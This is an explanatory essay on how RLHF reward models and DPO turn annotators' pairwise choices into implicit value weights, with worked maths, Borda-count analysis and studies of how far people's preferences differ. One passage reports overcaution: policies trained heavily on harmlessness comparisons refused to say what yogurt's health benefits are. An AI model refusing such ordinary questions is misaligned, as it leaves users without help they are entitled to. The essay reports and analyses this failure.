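# Representing diverse human preferences in one learned value trade-off

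## What is a learned value trade-off, and where does it come from?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. A language model is first trained on very large amounts of text, which teaches it to continue a passage. Answering a question well is a different skill, and no one has found a formula for a good answer that developers could use to train it. But people can pick the better of two answers, and they find this much easier than writing a good answer themselves. RLHF turns many of these choices into a numerical score, then trains the model to produce answers that score highly.

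A model's learned value trade-off is the settled rate at which it gives up one value, such as caution, for another, such as helpfulness. It comes from training on many choices between answers, which usually differ in more than one respect. Suppose someone asks how many painkillers she can take in a day. One answer gives a number of tablets, and another sends her to a pharmacist without giving a number. The first is more helpful and the second more cautious, so anyone who chooses between them gives up some of one value for some of the other.

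RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT at the end of 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook updated through November 2026, describes it as one component that developers use alongside training on problems with checkable answers, scoring against written rubrics, and feedback from other AI models. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. When an AI model judges in place of a person, it often makes the same kind of choice between two answers, and the rest of the process stays the same.

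### From a choice to a trained model

Developers start with a pretrained language model, called the base model. They first train it on example questions paired with good answers, so that it answers a question instead of adding more questions. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe became standard, was trained on roughly 10,000 such examples.

Developers then take a prompt, sample two or more candidate answers from the model, and show them to an annotator, a person recruited to compare or rate answers for training. A preference comparison is one person's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. It records only the prompt, the winner and the loser. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, but as Lambert notes, they reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. The winner need not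 be correct or even good, because the annotator only has to prefer it to the other answer.

From these comparisons developers train a reward model, which gives each answer a single number for how good it is. They usually make it out of the language model itself, by adding a small final layer that outputs one number. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two are related, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to a 1952 paper:

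P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are two answers to it, and r(x, y) is the score of answer y. The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. If the two answers have equal scores, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if y₁ scores 1 point higher than y₂, and to 95% if y₁ scores 3 points higher. Adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

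Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which y_w won and y_l lost, the logistic loss is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

and the training procedure adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average of this quantity over the whole dataset. If the reward model puts the winner 2 points ahead, the loss is 0.13. If it puts the winner 2 points behind, the loss is 2.13, and the parameters move a good deal further.

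The last step trains the policy, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

maximise over π: E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(· | x) ‖ π_ref(· | x))

The symbol π stands for the policy, and E[r(x, y)] is the average score of the answers it produces. The reference policy π_ref is the model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones and is zero when nothing has changed. Developers set β by hand to control how heavily that change is penalised. Without the penalty, the policy could start producing answers unlike any that annotators compared, where the reward model's scores are unreliable, or repeat a handful of high-scoring replies.

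This objective has an exact solution, at least on paper:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

### How weights arise that nobody wrote down

Helpfulness and caution appear nowhere in these formulas. To see how a weighting between them gets in anyway, suppose the score had the simple form

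r = w_h × helpfulness + w_c × caution

and let the two painkiller answers be pure cases. The number of tablets has helpfulness 1 and caution 0, and the referral has helpfulness 0 and caution 1. The gap between their scores is then w_h − w_c. If 70% of annotators choose the number, the average loss is lowest when σ(w_h − w_c) = 0.7, which gives w_h − w_c = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If only 40% choose it, the gap is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and caution now outweighs helpfulness. No one decided on 0.85 or on −0.41. Annotators picked answers, and the fitting procedure found the weights that best matched their picks.

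One pair of answers fixes only the difference between the weights, so finding each weight takes another comparison. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the answer that gives the number of tablets to a reply that is neither helpful nor cautious. Then w_h = ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, which leaves 0.54 for w_c. The rate of exchange is about 2.6, so an answer has to gain 2.6 units of caution to make up for losing one unit of helpfulness.

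A real reward model is a large neural network, and the relative importance it gives to different values is spread across its parameters rather than stored as a w_h or w_c that anyone could look up. These are its implicit weights, which the learned score encodes although nobody wrote them down. A rubric, by contrast, can state its weights openly. One template that Lambert reprints gives each criterion an importance from 1 to 10. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write that when annotators disagree, reward modelling fixes trade-offs among competing values while obscuring how it resolved them.

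The toy example is close to practice. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) examines reward models that give each answer a single score and are trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Training on this mix necessarily produces some balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, whether or not anyone intended it.

Researchers can partly infer the implicit weights from the comparisons. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measures which traits the winning answers tend to have in three preference datasets, using a strength score that is positive where the choices favour a trait and negative where they go against it. Longer answers were favoured in all three, with scores of 0.34 in MultiPref, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general arena data. Politeness scored 0.14 in MultiPref and 0.15 in PRISM but only 0.01 in the arena data.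 The overall profiles were similar, so these datasets would not produce wildly different models, but a developer who switched from MultiPref or PRISM to the arena data would lower the weight on politeness without deciding to.

The weights can also be wrong. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports policies trained partly on harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. When harmlessness was weighted heavily, these policies refused to answer questions such as what the health benefits of yogurt are. The reward model used in training gave those refusals high scores, while a second reward model that was not used in training marked them down. Presumably no annotator thinks yogurt is a dangerous subject, but the comparisons still produced a high weight on refusing, which carried over to prompts that called for no caution.

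### What 70% can mean

Suppose 1,000 annotators each judge the painkiller pair once, and 700 choose the answer that gives the number of tablets. Two different populations could produce this result. In one, everyone is unsure but leans the same way, and each person asked on ten different days would choose the number about seven times. In the other, 700 people would choose the number every time and 300 would choose the referral every time.

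The reward model is identical for both populations. If d is the gap between the two scores, the average loss is −0.7 ln σ(d) − 0.3 ln(1 − σ(d)), which depends on the choices only through their overall shares. In both populations, the loss reaches its minimum of 0.61 at d = 0.85, so a developer cannot detect the divided population from a poor fit. Agreement between annotators does not distinguish the populations either, because two people drawn at random make the same choice 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) in both. The populations differ in who made which choice over repeated judgments, but the standard loss ignores this information. It is an example of hidden context, which is anything that affects a judgment but is not given to the reward model.

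The difference matters more once the policy is trained. If the reference policy assigns equal probability to the two answers, and we ignore all others, the exact solution above with β = 1 gives the number of tablets 70% of the time, which matches how often the annotators chose it. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of that answer over the referral by (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, about 4,800, so the policy almost never gives the referral. This is harmless in the population where everyone slightly prefers the number, since they nearly always get it. But in the divided population, 300 people in every 1,000 almost never get the answer they would always have chosen.

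The usual reading of the Bradley–Terry model fits only the mild population. As Halpern and colleagues explain, it treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicting choices as noisy observations of one underlying truth. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) rejects this reading for mixed groups because pooled comparisons yield a score that depends on how developers sampled the comparisons and on the model and loss they fitted, not a neutral "human preference". Under ideal conditions, that score ranks answers by the Borda count, a classical voting rule.

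### Training without a separate reward model

Many developers skip the reward model. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. DPO never computes a separate score, but its derivation shows that it still has the same problem.

They start from the exact solution of the penalised objective and turn it around, so that it expresses the score in terms of the policy:

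r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term is Z(x), a sum over every possible answer, which no one can compute in practice. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and Z(x) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

loss = −log σ(β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)))

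This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-ratios in place of the scores. Lowering it raises the probability of winning answers relative to losing ones. The policy therefore acts as an implicit reward model and relies on the same assumption about how choices relate to scores. In the painkiller example, the implicit gap at the minimum of the DPO loss is 0.85 for both the mild population and the divided one. DPO saves a great deal of computing and engineering, but it doesn't help decide whose preferences should count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reaches the same conclusion.

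### The claim to be tested

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that "a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society of humans." They class the problem as fundamental, meaning that fully overcoming it would take a method that is no longer RLHF. They argue that people differ in preferences, expertise and abilities, but current techniques treat these differences as noise, so the majority wins where preferences conflict, possibly at the expense of under-represented groups. As evidence of disagreement, they cite three well-known RLHF projects in which annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers between 63% and 77% of the time.

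Those rates show that annotators often disagree, but not why, because carelessness, hard questions and firm differences in values can all produce the same rate. "The majority wins" also needs qualifying. In the two-answer example, the score still reflects the minority, since the gap of 0.85 is smaller than a unanimous group would produce. The policy, trained with a weak penalty, then gives the majority's answer almost every time, even though only 70% preferred it.

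The claim also raises separate questions about whether one score can represent a group and whether it serves the group well. To represent the group, the score would have to let someone recover what its members prefer, which is already impossible for the divided population above. A score that loses track of who disagreed might still favour answers that leave people well off on average, but it might also fail to. Casper and colleagues imagine one type of answer that an annotator always values at 1, and another that she values at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, where she overlooks its merits. Because comparisons record which answer she prefers but not by how much, they favour the first type 60 to 40, even though her own ratings give the second an average value of 4.

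The score also depends on whose judgments go into it. The target population, the people whose preferences a model is meant to reflect, may be everyone who uses it, while the comparisons come from a much smaller group that the developer hired. A score could summarise those annotators' judgments perfectly and still be wrong for the users. Even if one person did all the judging, a weighting that suits questions about painkillers may be absurd for questions about yogurt. Casper and colleagues list the difficulty of capturing even one person's values in a reward function as another fundamental problem, because those values shift with context and over time.

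## How much do people's preferences differ, and does comparison data show it?

If everyone wanted the same balance of helpfulness and caution, one score could serve them all. It is hard to tell from preference comparisons how much people differ, because annotators can only choose among the answers they are shown. If every candidate answer to a question about grief is secular, the data won't show that an annotator would have preferred a religious one.

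In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) asked a large sample of the public to choose between deliberately varied answers. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models to see whether the models' answers covered the range of answers people chose.

### Fifteen thousand people and sixty everyday prompts

The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each sample matched the national population in age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched it in race. The 60 prompts were ordinary chatbot requests, such as "Who were the Normans?" and "Help me talk to my mom." Each participant saw 20 of them, chosen at random, and picked the best of four short answers for each.

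For 70% of the prompts, the answers varied along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey, a long-running international survey. One dimension runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values (reason, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). For each of these prompts, two answers leaned toward opposite ends of the dimension, a third was balanced, and the fourth was the default answer of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, where most of the researchers work. The researchers chose these two dimensions after a pilot with about 200 people per country, in which participants could also write the answers they would have liked.

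A traditional choice counts as 0, a balanced one as 0.5 and a secular-rational one as 1, and a participant's score is the average over her choices. The other dimension is scored the same way, from survival at 0 to self-expression at 1. In every country the scores cluster around the middle, but a substantial share of people fall clearly into each of the four corners. The five countries look much alike on requests for travel tips and writing help, although Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions capture large differences between countries on questions about God or abortion.

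But these scores rest on very few choices. Zhang and colleagues excluded every choice of the default answer because it usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. American participants chose the default 61% of the time, and Indian participants 35%. Each American saw about 14 prompts on the two dimensions, which leaves roughly five choices, or fewer than three per dimension. After three choices, someone picking at random among the other three answers would have a score other than 0.5 about 74% of the time (20 of the 27 possible sequences). Some of the spread within each country is therefore probably due to chance, and the scores alone don't show how much.

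Putting the default answers back in shifts the scores towards self-expression, but a significant share of people in every country remain on the survival side, and the balance between traditional and secular-rational choices holds. A majority of American choices went to the default answer, which nobody had designed to express any particular values. This suggests that for many everyday requests people mostly wanted a good ordinary reply.

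### What the models offered

To place the models on the same scale, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each answer with the balanced one that participants had seen. Its labels matched the hand-made ones 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the dimension. In English, nearly every model's answers favored both secular-rational and self-expression values. The models' answers matched 41% of the human preference scores, where a score counted as matched if it was at least as high as the lowest model score on both dimensions. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the models.

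The 41% is a rough figure because chance affects the participants' scores. Chance cannot explain why the models cluster in one corner, though, because each model's score is an average over all the prompts and repeated runs. The 41% also applies only to English. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values.

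The range of answers annotators can choose from matters more for training. Developers usually show them at most four answers, each sampled independently from a model. Averaged across the models, a set of four included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. More randomness in the choice of words did not reliably help. When GPT-4o answered "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, all four replies began with "Of course!" and most went on to ask what was on the user's mind.

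### Why more annotators would not help

The reward model's loss shows why such candidates hide preferences. Suppose the score has the form

r = w_t × tradition + w_d × detail

and that an annotator compares two secular answers, so that tradition is 0 for both. The gap between their scores is then

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = w_d × (detail₁ − detail₂)

The weight w_t has dropped out of the loss, which is the same whether w_t is 5, 0 or −5. Training on comparisons of this kind therefore can't determine w_t, however many there are. An annotator who would have preferred a religious answer still has to choose between two secular ones, and if she picks the more detailed one, the data records only her preference for detail.

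Zhang and colleagues tested how serious this is. They took prompts from PRISM, one of the most diverse public preference datasets, and used GPT-4o as a simulated annotator that always chose the answer closest to one target value, such as tradition. They trained two Llama models on these choices and measured the win rate, which is how often the annotator preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's. A win rate of 50% means the annotator had no overall preference for the trained model's answers.

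They prepared the candidate answers in three ways. The first set came from a single Llama model that answered each prompt several times independently. The second was PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models. For the third, they asked the single Llama model to write four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The instruction doesn't mention tradition, survival or any other particular value. They call this method negatively correlated sampling, because once the set includes one kind of answer, another of the same kind is less likely.

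These are the win rates for the smaller Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, after direct preference optimization:

| Target value | One model, independent answers | 21 models, independent answers | One model, four different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Secular-rational | 52.8% | 52.7% | 70.1% |
| Survival | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Self-expression | 67.6% | 63.2% | 95.8% |

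Using 21 models instead of one helped a little with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for deliberately different answers. The same held for the other training methods and for the larger Llama model. Across runs that changed the model's parameters, win rates ranged from 43% to 68% with independent answers and from 55% to 96% with deliberately different ones. Even secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models already favour, were easier to learn from varied answers, because a choice among four answers that all lean the same way shows little about how much a person values that leaning.

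The failure with ordinary candidates is convincing because the test was so favourable. The simulated annotator chose answers by a single, fixed value, and the same judge did both the labelling and the grading. If training cannot pick up a preference this clean, it is unlikely to pick up the same preference from busy people who also care about length and tone. The models were clearly able to write traditional answers, since the same Llama model, when asked for variety, included one in 60% of its sets of four and a survival-oriented answer in 53%.

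The new method's success is less certain to carry over because, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, they showed it only for these two dimensions. A model asked for "diverse values" will write what it associates with that phrase, and people may disagree in ways that its responses do not cover.

Community Alignment, a public dataset built with this method, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The instructions asked annotators to give their own opinion and to ignore what the company or other people might value. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so anyone can see directly how far they disagreed. PRISM and Anthropic's HH-RLHF have only one annotator per prompt, so they can't directly show how far people disagree about the same answers.

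The annotators were less representative than the survey participants. They needed some English even to judge answers in Hindi or Italian, they were more educated than the general population, and 69% of those in India were men. The researchers could extract subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education.

### Why annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined disagreement between annotators in two datasets of mostly real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each judged by four annotators, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, each judged by three to five. After setting aside pairs on which annotators had only slight preferences, the paper found that annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

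They then read samples of these cases and sorted the causes into four classes:

- **Underspecified task.** The prompt allows more than one reasonable reading. Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another displayed a command prompt. This contributed to 20% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 22% in HelpSteer2.
- **Style.** Annotators differ over length, formatting, technical depth or literary taste. Length was the most common cause of all, at 38% and 44%. One pair answered a question about gold and silver necklaces in 356 words and in 53.
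- **Refusals.** Annotators differ over whether the model should decline, or over how it should do so. Individual categories in this class reached 20% in MultiPref but never exceeded 4% in HelpSteer2.
- **Errors.** At least one answer contains a mistake or has broken down, and annotators either missed the flaw or gave it different weight. This accounted for 14% and 24%.

The shares add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. They also come from small samples. The researchers built the categories on 100 cases from each dataset and checked them on 50 more. In that check, three of the researchers agreed only moderately about which causes applied, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

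*Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites this work as showing that pure annotation error explains fewer than 25% of the disagreements. It defines annotation error as a label given for an invalid reason, such as a misclick or a misread instruction, as opposed to legitimate variation between people. The error class, however, covers mistakes in the models' answers, and two attentive annotators can disagree about how much a small factual slip matters in an otherwise excellent reply. Careless clicks could also have been counted in the other classes, since a researcher trying to explain why two people disagreed about answers of different lengths will usually find a reason.

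Most of the remaining three-quarters of disagreements concern length and layout rather than moral or political values. They still involve trade-offs, because a longer answer gives up brevity for completeness, and a single score fixes the relative weight of the two. But a user who gets too many bullet points loses less than one who gets a refusal when she needs an answer. The disagreements closest to the painkiller example, in which helpfulness competes with caution, are in the refusal class. Their share depends heavily on which prompts a dataset contains.

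Published data often doesn't show how much annotators disagree. Xu and colleagues note that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or merge several judgments into one label. *Diverging Preferences* reports that the original public release of HelpSteer2 also left out the examples with high disagreement. HelpSteer2's creators later released the individual judgments, including those for the examples they had dropped.

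### Evidence that people differ less

Some results suggest more agreement. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) collected about 23,000 judgments from 550 raters on 2,262 requests for advice, with ten raters judging each request. Each request poses a choice between two actions, one of which expresses empathy, assertiveness, impulsiveness or emotion regulation. In one, a manager who fears layoffs must decide whether to admit it to her team or keep her composure.

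Raters from different demographic groups chose the action that expressed the trait at similar rates. Raters from England, the US and elsewhere all chose the empathetic action 42% of the time, and women and men both chose the assertive action 49% of the time. The largest gap between the main age groups was six percentage points: raters aged 18 to 34 chose the empathetic action 47% of the time, and those aged 45 to 54 chose it 41%. Background seems to matter more for some other judgments, such as what counts as offensive language.

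Flat averages like these are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Suppose one group always chooses the empathetic action at work and never at home, while another does the reverse. If half the scenarios are about work and half about home, both groups average 50% despite disagreeing on every scenario. The mix of scenarios also keeps the averages near the middle, because the researchers had a model write some to favour the trait, some to oppose it and some to be finely balanced. Most of the raters lived in the US or the UK, so the study provides little evidence about differences between distant cultures.

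In the same data, the ten raters split on many scenarios. The 25 models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested varied far less than the raters did on these scenarios. Even where raters divided about evenly, a single model asked repeatedly recommended the same action more than 91% of the time on average. Ten models from different families agreed with one another at least 83% of the time. The models included Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4, which are newer than those in the five-country survey, so the tendency of different models to give similar answers has persisted across at least one new generation.

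Nationality, age and gender seem to be poor guides to what someone wants from an everyday answer. In the five-country survey, preferences also varied widely within each country but differed little between countries. This is awkward for developers, because a separate weighting for each country would do little about disagreements between people in the same country, though it would help a lot if preferences split neatly by country.

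### Choices that may not be preferences

Everything so far assumes that people prefer the answers they choose, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that annotators often have no preference to report. They draw on sixty years of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse showed that many people gave close to random answers when asked the same political questions months apart, apparently because they had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often build a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, which is why "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices.

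Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types. A non-attitude is a response from someone who has no view. A constructed preference is one the annotator forms during the task and might form differently tomorrow. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the process, such as the annotator misunderstanding the scale or not reading the answer being rated. The rest are genuine preferences, some of which are still unsettled.

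To tell these apart, they propose asking the same person again, either later, in other words, with the two answers in the opposite order, or through a different question about the same underlying value. Simply repeating the question would also distinguish the mild population from the divided one in the painkiller example, because people in the divided population would always repeat their answer, while those in the mild one would do so only 58% of the time. None of these tests detects annotators who understand the question differently but consistently, such as one who takes "helpful" to mean informative and another who takes it to mean comforting.

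Existing datasets contain enough accidental repeats for a first check of whether annotators rate consistently. In PRISM, researchers found 683 cases in which one annotator had rated two nearly identical items, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One annotator scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classed the 44 cases with identical prompts, answers and models as 25 non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four artefacts and one genuine but unsettled preference.

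These proportions don't show how much preference data consists of non-attitudes, because all 44 cases were inconsistent to begin with and the researchers classified them by their own judgment. The cases also fit poorly with the argument that non-attitudes are common in judgments about values. All 25 non-attitudes concerned greetings, thanks or plain facts. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and none of those was a non-attitude. People can be expected to lack a stable opinion about a reply to "Hello", and this is little evidence of whether they have one about refusals.

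The second dataset, PluriHarms, is more relevant to safety. Its 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. On three pairs of prompts that made the same request in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% differed by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help with disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another version of the same request. Most annotators were therefore fairly steady, but a sizeable minority responded strongly to the wording.

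Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency skews results in one direction. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and removing the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. I would be wary of this result because it depends on a different measure, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary overall. Someone who carefully separates an innocent question about self-harm from a dangerous one gets a high inconsistency score for doing so. A developer who filtered annotators this way could remove discerning or permissive people along with careless ones, and would make the model more cautious.

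The objection weakens claims of diversity that rest on disagreement alone. Suppose all annotators share the same preference on every question but answer 30% of the questions by tossing a coin. Each then gives the shared answer 85% of the time, and any two agree 74.5% of the time. That is within the 63% to 77% range that Casper and colleagues cite as evidence of disagreement, even though these annotators' preferences are identical. The spread of scores in the five-country survey may also partly reflect random answers, because each person made so few choices.

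But random answers can also hide real differences. If 90% of one group and 10% of another prefer an answer, and everyone tosses a coin on 30% of questions, the recorded shares are 78% and 22%, so the groups can look more alike in the data than they are. This problem doesn't affect the experiments on candidate answers, because the simulated annotator had a fixed preference by design. Training still failed to capture that preference when the candidates were too similar.

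One reply to the objection is that a reward model could allow for noise, for example by estimating how reliable each annotator is. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such methods exist, but argue that the types of response need different remedies. They think developers should discard answers that carry no information, but ask a better question when the answer depends on the wording. They also grant that someone who chooses one answer in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

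Asking annotators to judge some items twice would be a cheap, basic check on their consistency. One estimate is that repeating 5% of the items in a task with 10,000 judgments, at 50 cents each, would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. The check would expose annotators who answer at random, but it would not show whether they had no opinion or formed a new one each time.

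## What does a single reward model learn from people who disagree?

Even if every annotator has a settled preference about every pair of answers and reports it honestly, a reward model trained on their choices has to give each answer one number, so it has to combine preferences that conflict. Standard Bradley–Terry training combines them in the same way as a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda score is the average probability that a random annotator prefers it to another candidate drawn at random. With enough data, the reward model ranks answers by this score, even if the annotators' choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

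The option with the highest Borda score can differ from the one most people like best. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Red beats green in all five rankings and blue in two, for a total of 7 wins. Blue beats both red and green in three rankings, for 6 wins, and green beats blue in two, for 2 wins. Red therefore has the highest Borda score, although three of the five people like blue best.

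### Why the scores follow Borda

The proof takes one prompt and assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair of answers compared equally often, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Write P(a ≻ b) for the share of annotators who prefer answer a to answer b. The loss is then, up to a constant factor,

loss = −Σ P(a ≻ b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs of different answers

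The score r(a) appears only in the terms for pairs that include a. If r(a) rises slightly, the terms for a and one opponent b change at the rate

σ(r(a) − r(b)) − P(a ≻ b)

which is the share the model predicts for a minus the share a actually gets. At the minimum of the loss these differences add up to zero over all of a's opponents, so

Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b P(a ≻ b)

The left side is a's total predicted wins, and the right side is its total actual wins, which equals its Borda score times the number of opponents. The percentages predicted from the fitted scores can all be wrong, as long as each answer's predicted total matches its actual total.

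To show that more wins mean a higher score, we add ½ to both sides. Since σ(0) = ½, the left side becomes f(r(a)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all answers b, including a. The function f is the same for every answer and always increases with t, so one answer has a higher score than another exactly when it has more actual wins.

If everyone prefers one answer to all the others, its score grows without limit. Developers can prevent this with a small penalty on large scores. The ranking remains the Borda ranking because the penalty only adds another increasing term to f.

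Halpern and colleagues trace the equation between predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper on tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. Bradley and Terry found it again in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957, but all of them assumed that the outcomes really followed what is now called the Bradley–Terry model. In 2009 Lowell Bruce Anderson and colleagues stated the result in nearly the form above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) restated it for RLHF and showed that it covers every kind of hidden context. For example, if some annotators judge helpfulness and others harmlessness, the result applies as if the two criteria were groups of voters.

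Real reward models don't meet the proof's conditions. The same parameters produce the scores for all answers to all prompts, so training can't adjust one score without affecting others. Halpern and colleagues describe cases in which a model restricted in this way ranks the answer every annotator prefers below the alternative. The theorem is best read as describing where training leads when the network is flexible and the data plentiful.

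The policy inherits the reward model's ranking, because the answers with the highest scores gain the most probability relative to the reference policy. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that the Borda count still fails key requirements of voting theory when training includes a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

### A minority with a lot at stake

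Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer, and most of them come from high-income families. Most customers would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns not to mention it, even to students who need it.

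Suppose 80% of users slightly prefer an answer that leaves out the grant and get a utility of 1 from it. The other 20% badly need the information and get 10 from an answer that mentions it. Each group gets 0 from the other answer. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, at 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for leaving it out. But only 20% of comparisons favour mentioning it, so the reward model scores that answer lower, with a gap of ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability and β is 0.1, the trained policy mentions the grant about once in a million replies.

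The gap would be −1.39 whether the grant were worth 2 or 1,000 to the low-income students. Mentioning the grant is better on average whenever it is worth more than 4 to them, but the comparisons record only that they prefer the mention.

A better fitting procedure can't recover the missing information. Suppose one answer is worth 0 to everyone, while a second is worth 3 to half the annotators and −1 to the other half. The second answer has the higher average value, 1. If its values were 1 and −3 instead, its average would be −1, and the first answer would be better. Half the annotators prefer the second answer in both cases, so any method that uses only the comparisons must treat the cases alike and get at least one of them wrong.

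If users rated each answer by how much it was worth to them, ordinary least-squares regression would learn the averages of 2.0 and 0.8. But this only works if one person's 10 means as much as another's, and even the same annotator doesn't always use the scale consistently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, with more than two candidates, an answer's Borda score is also the share of candidates that each person ranks below it, averaged over everyone. Once an answer is at the top of someone's ranking, she can't raise its score any further, however much she needs it. If her utilities for the candidates follow a bell curve, a step from good to excellent also passes fewer candidates than an equal gain in utility near the middle, so very strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of utilities.

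One might guess that the trouble arises only when the majority is on the wrong side, but it can arise even when the majority always agrees with average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a population with these values:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Worth to 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
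| Average utility | 6.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Total share of wins against the other two | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Most people prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, which is also the order of the averages. But A beats C by only 60 to 40, while B beats C by 90 to 10, and those extra wins make the reward model rank B first. So "the majority wins" doesn't quite describe what reward models do. Only 30% of people like B best, but it wins because nobody ranks it last.

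### When Borda gets the average right

Borda does rank answers by average utility if people's deviations from each answer's average utility are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for every answer. This holds for most ordinary distributions, including normal and uniform ones. Of any two answers, the one with the higher average then does at least as well in comparisons with every other answer, so it wins more comparisons overall.

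This is plausible when the candidates differ mainly in how well they are written and annotators make similar errors about all of them. It fails for the grant, because mentioning it is worth anywhere from 0 to 10 depending on the user, while leaving it out is worth only 0 to 1. Trade-offs between values often affect people this unevenly. A refusal matters little to most people but a lot to a few, and a religious answer to a question about grief may mean a great deal to some readers and nothing to others.

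Borda also has defenders, including Halpern and colleagues, who say it favours broadly acceptable answers over polarising ones. In the colour example, nobody ranks red last, while two of the five people rank blue last, so red is a reasonable compromise if the group must choose one colour. The classic complaint is that this also rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

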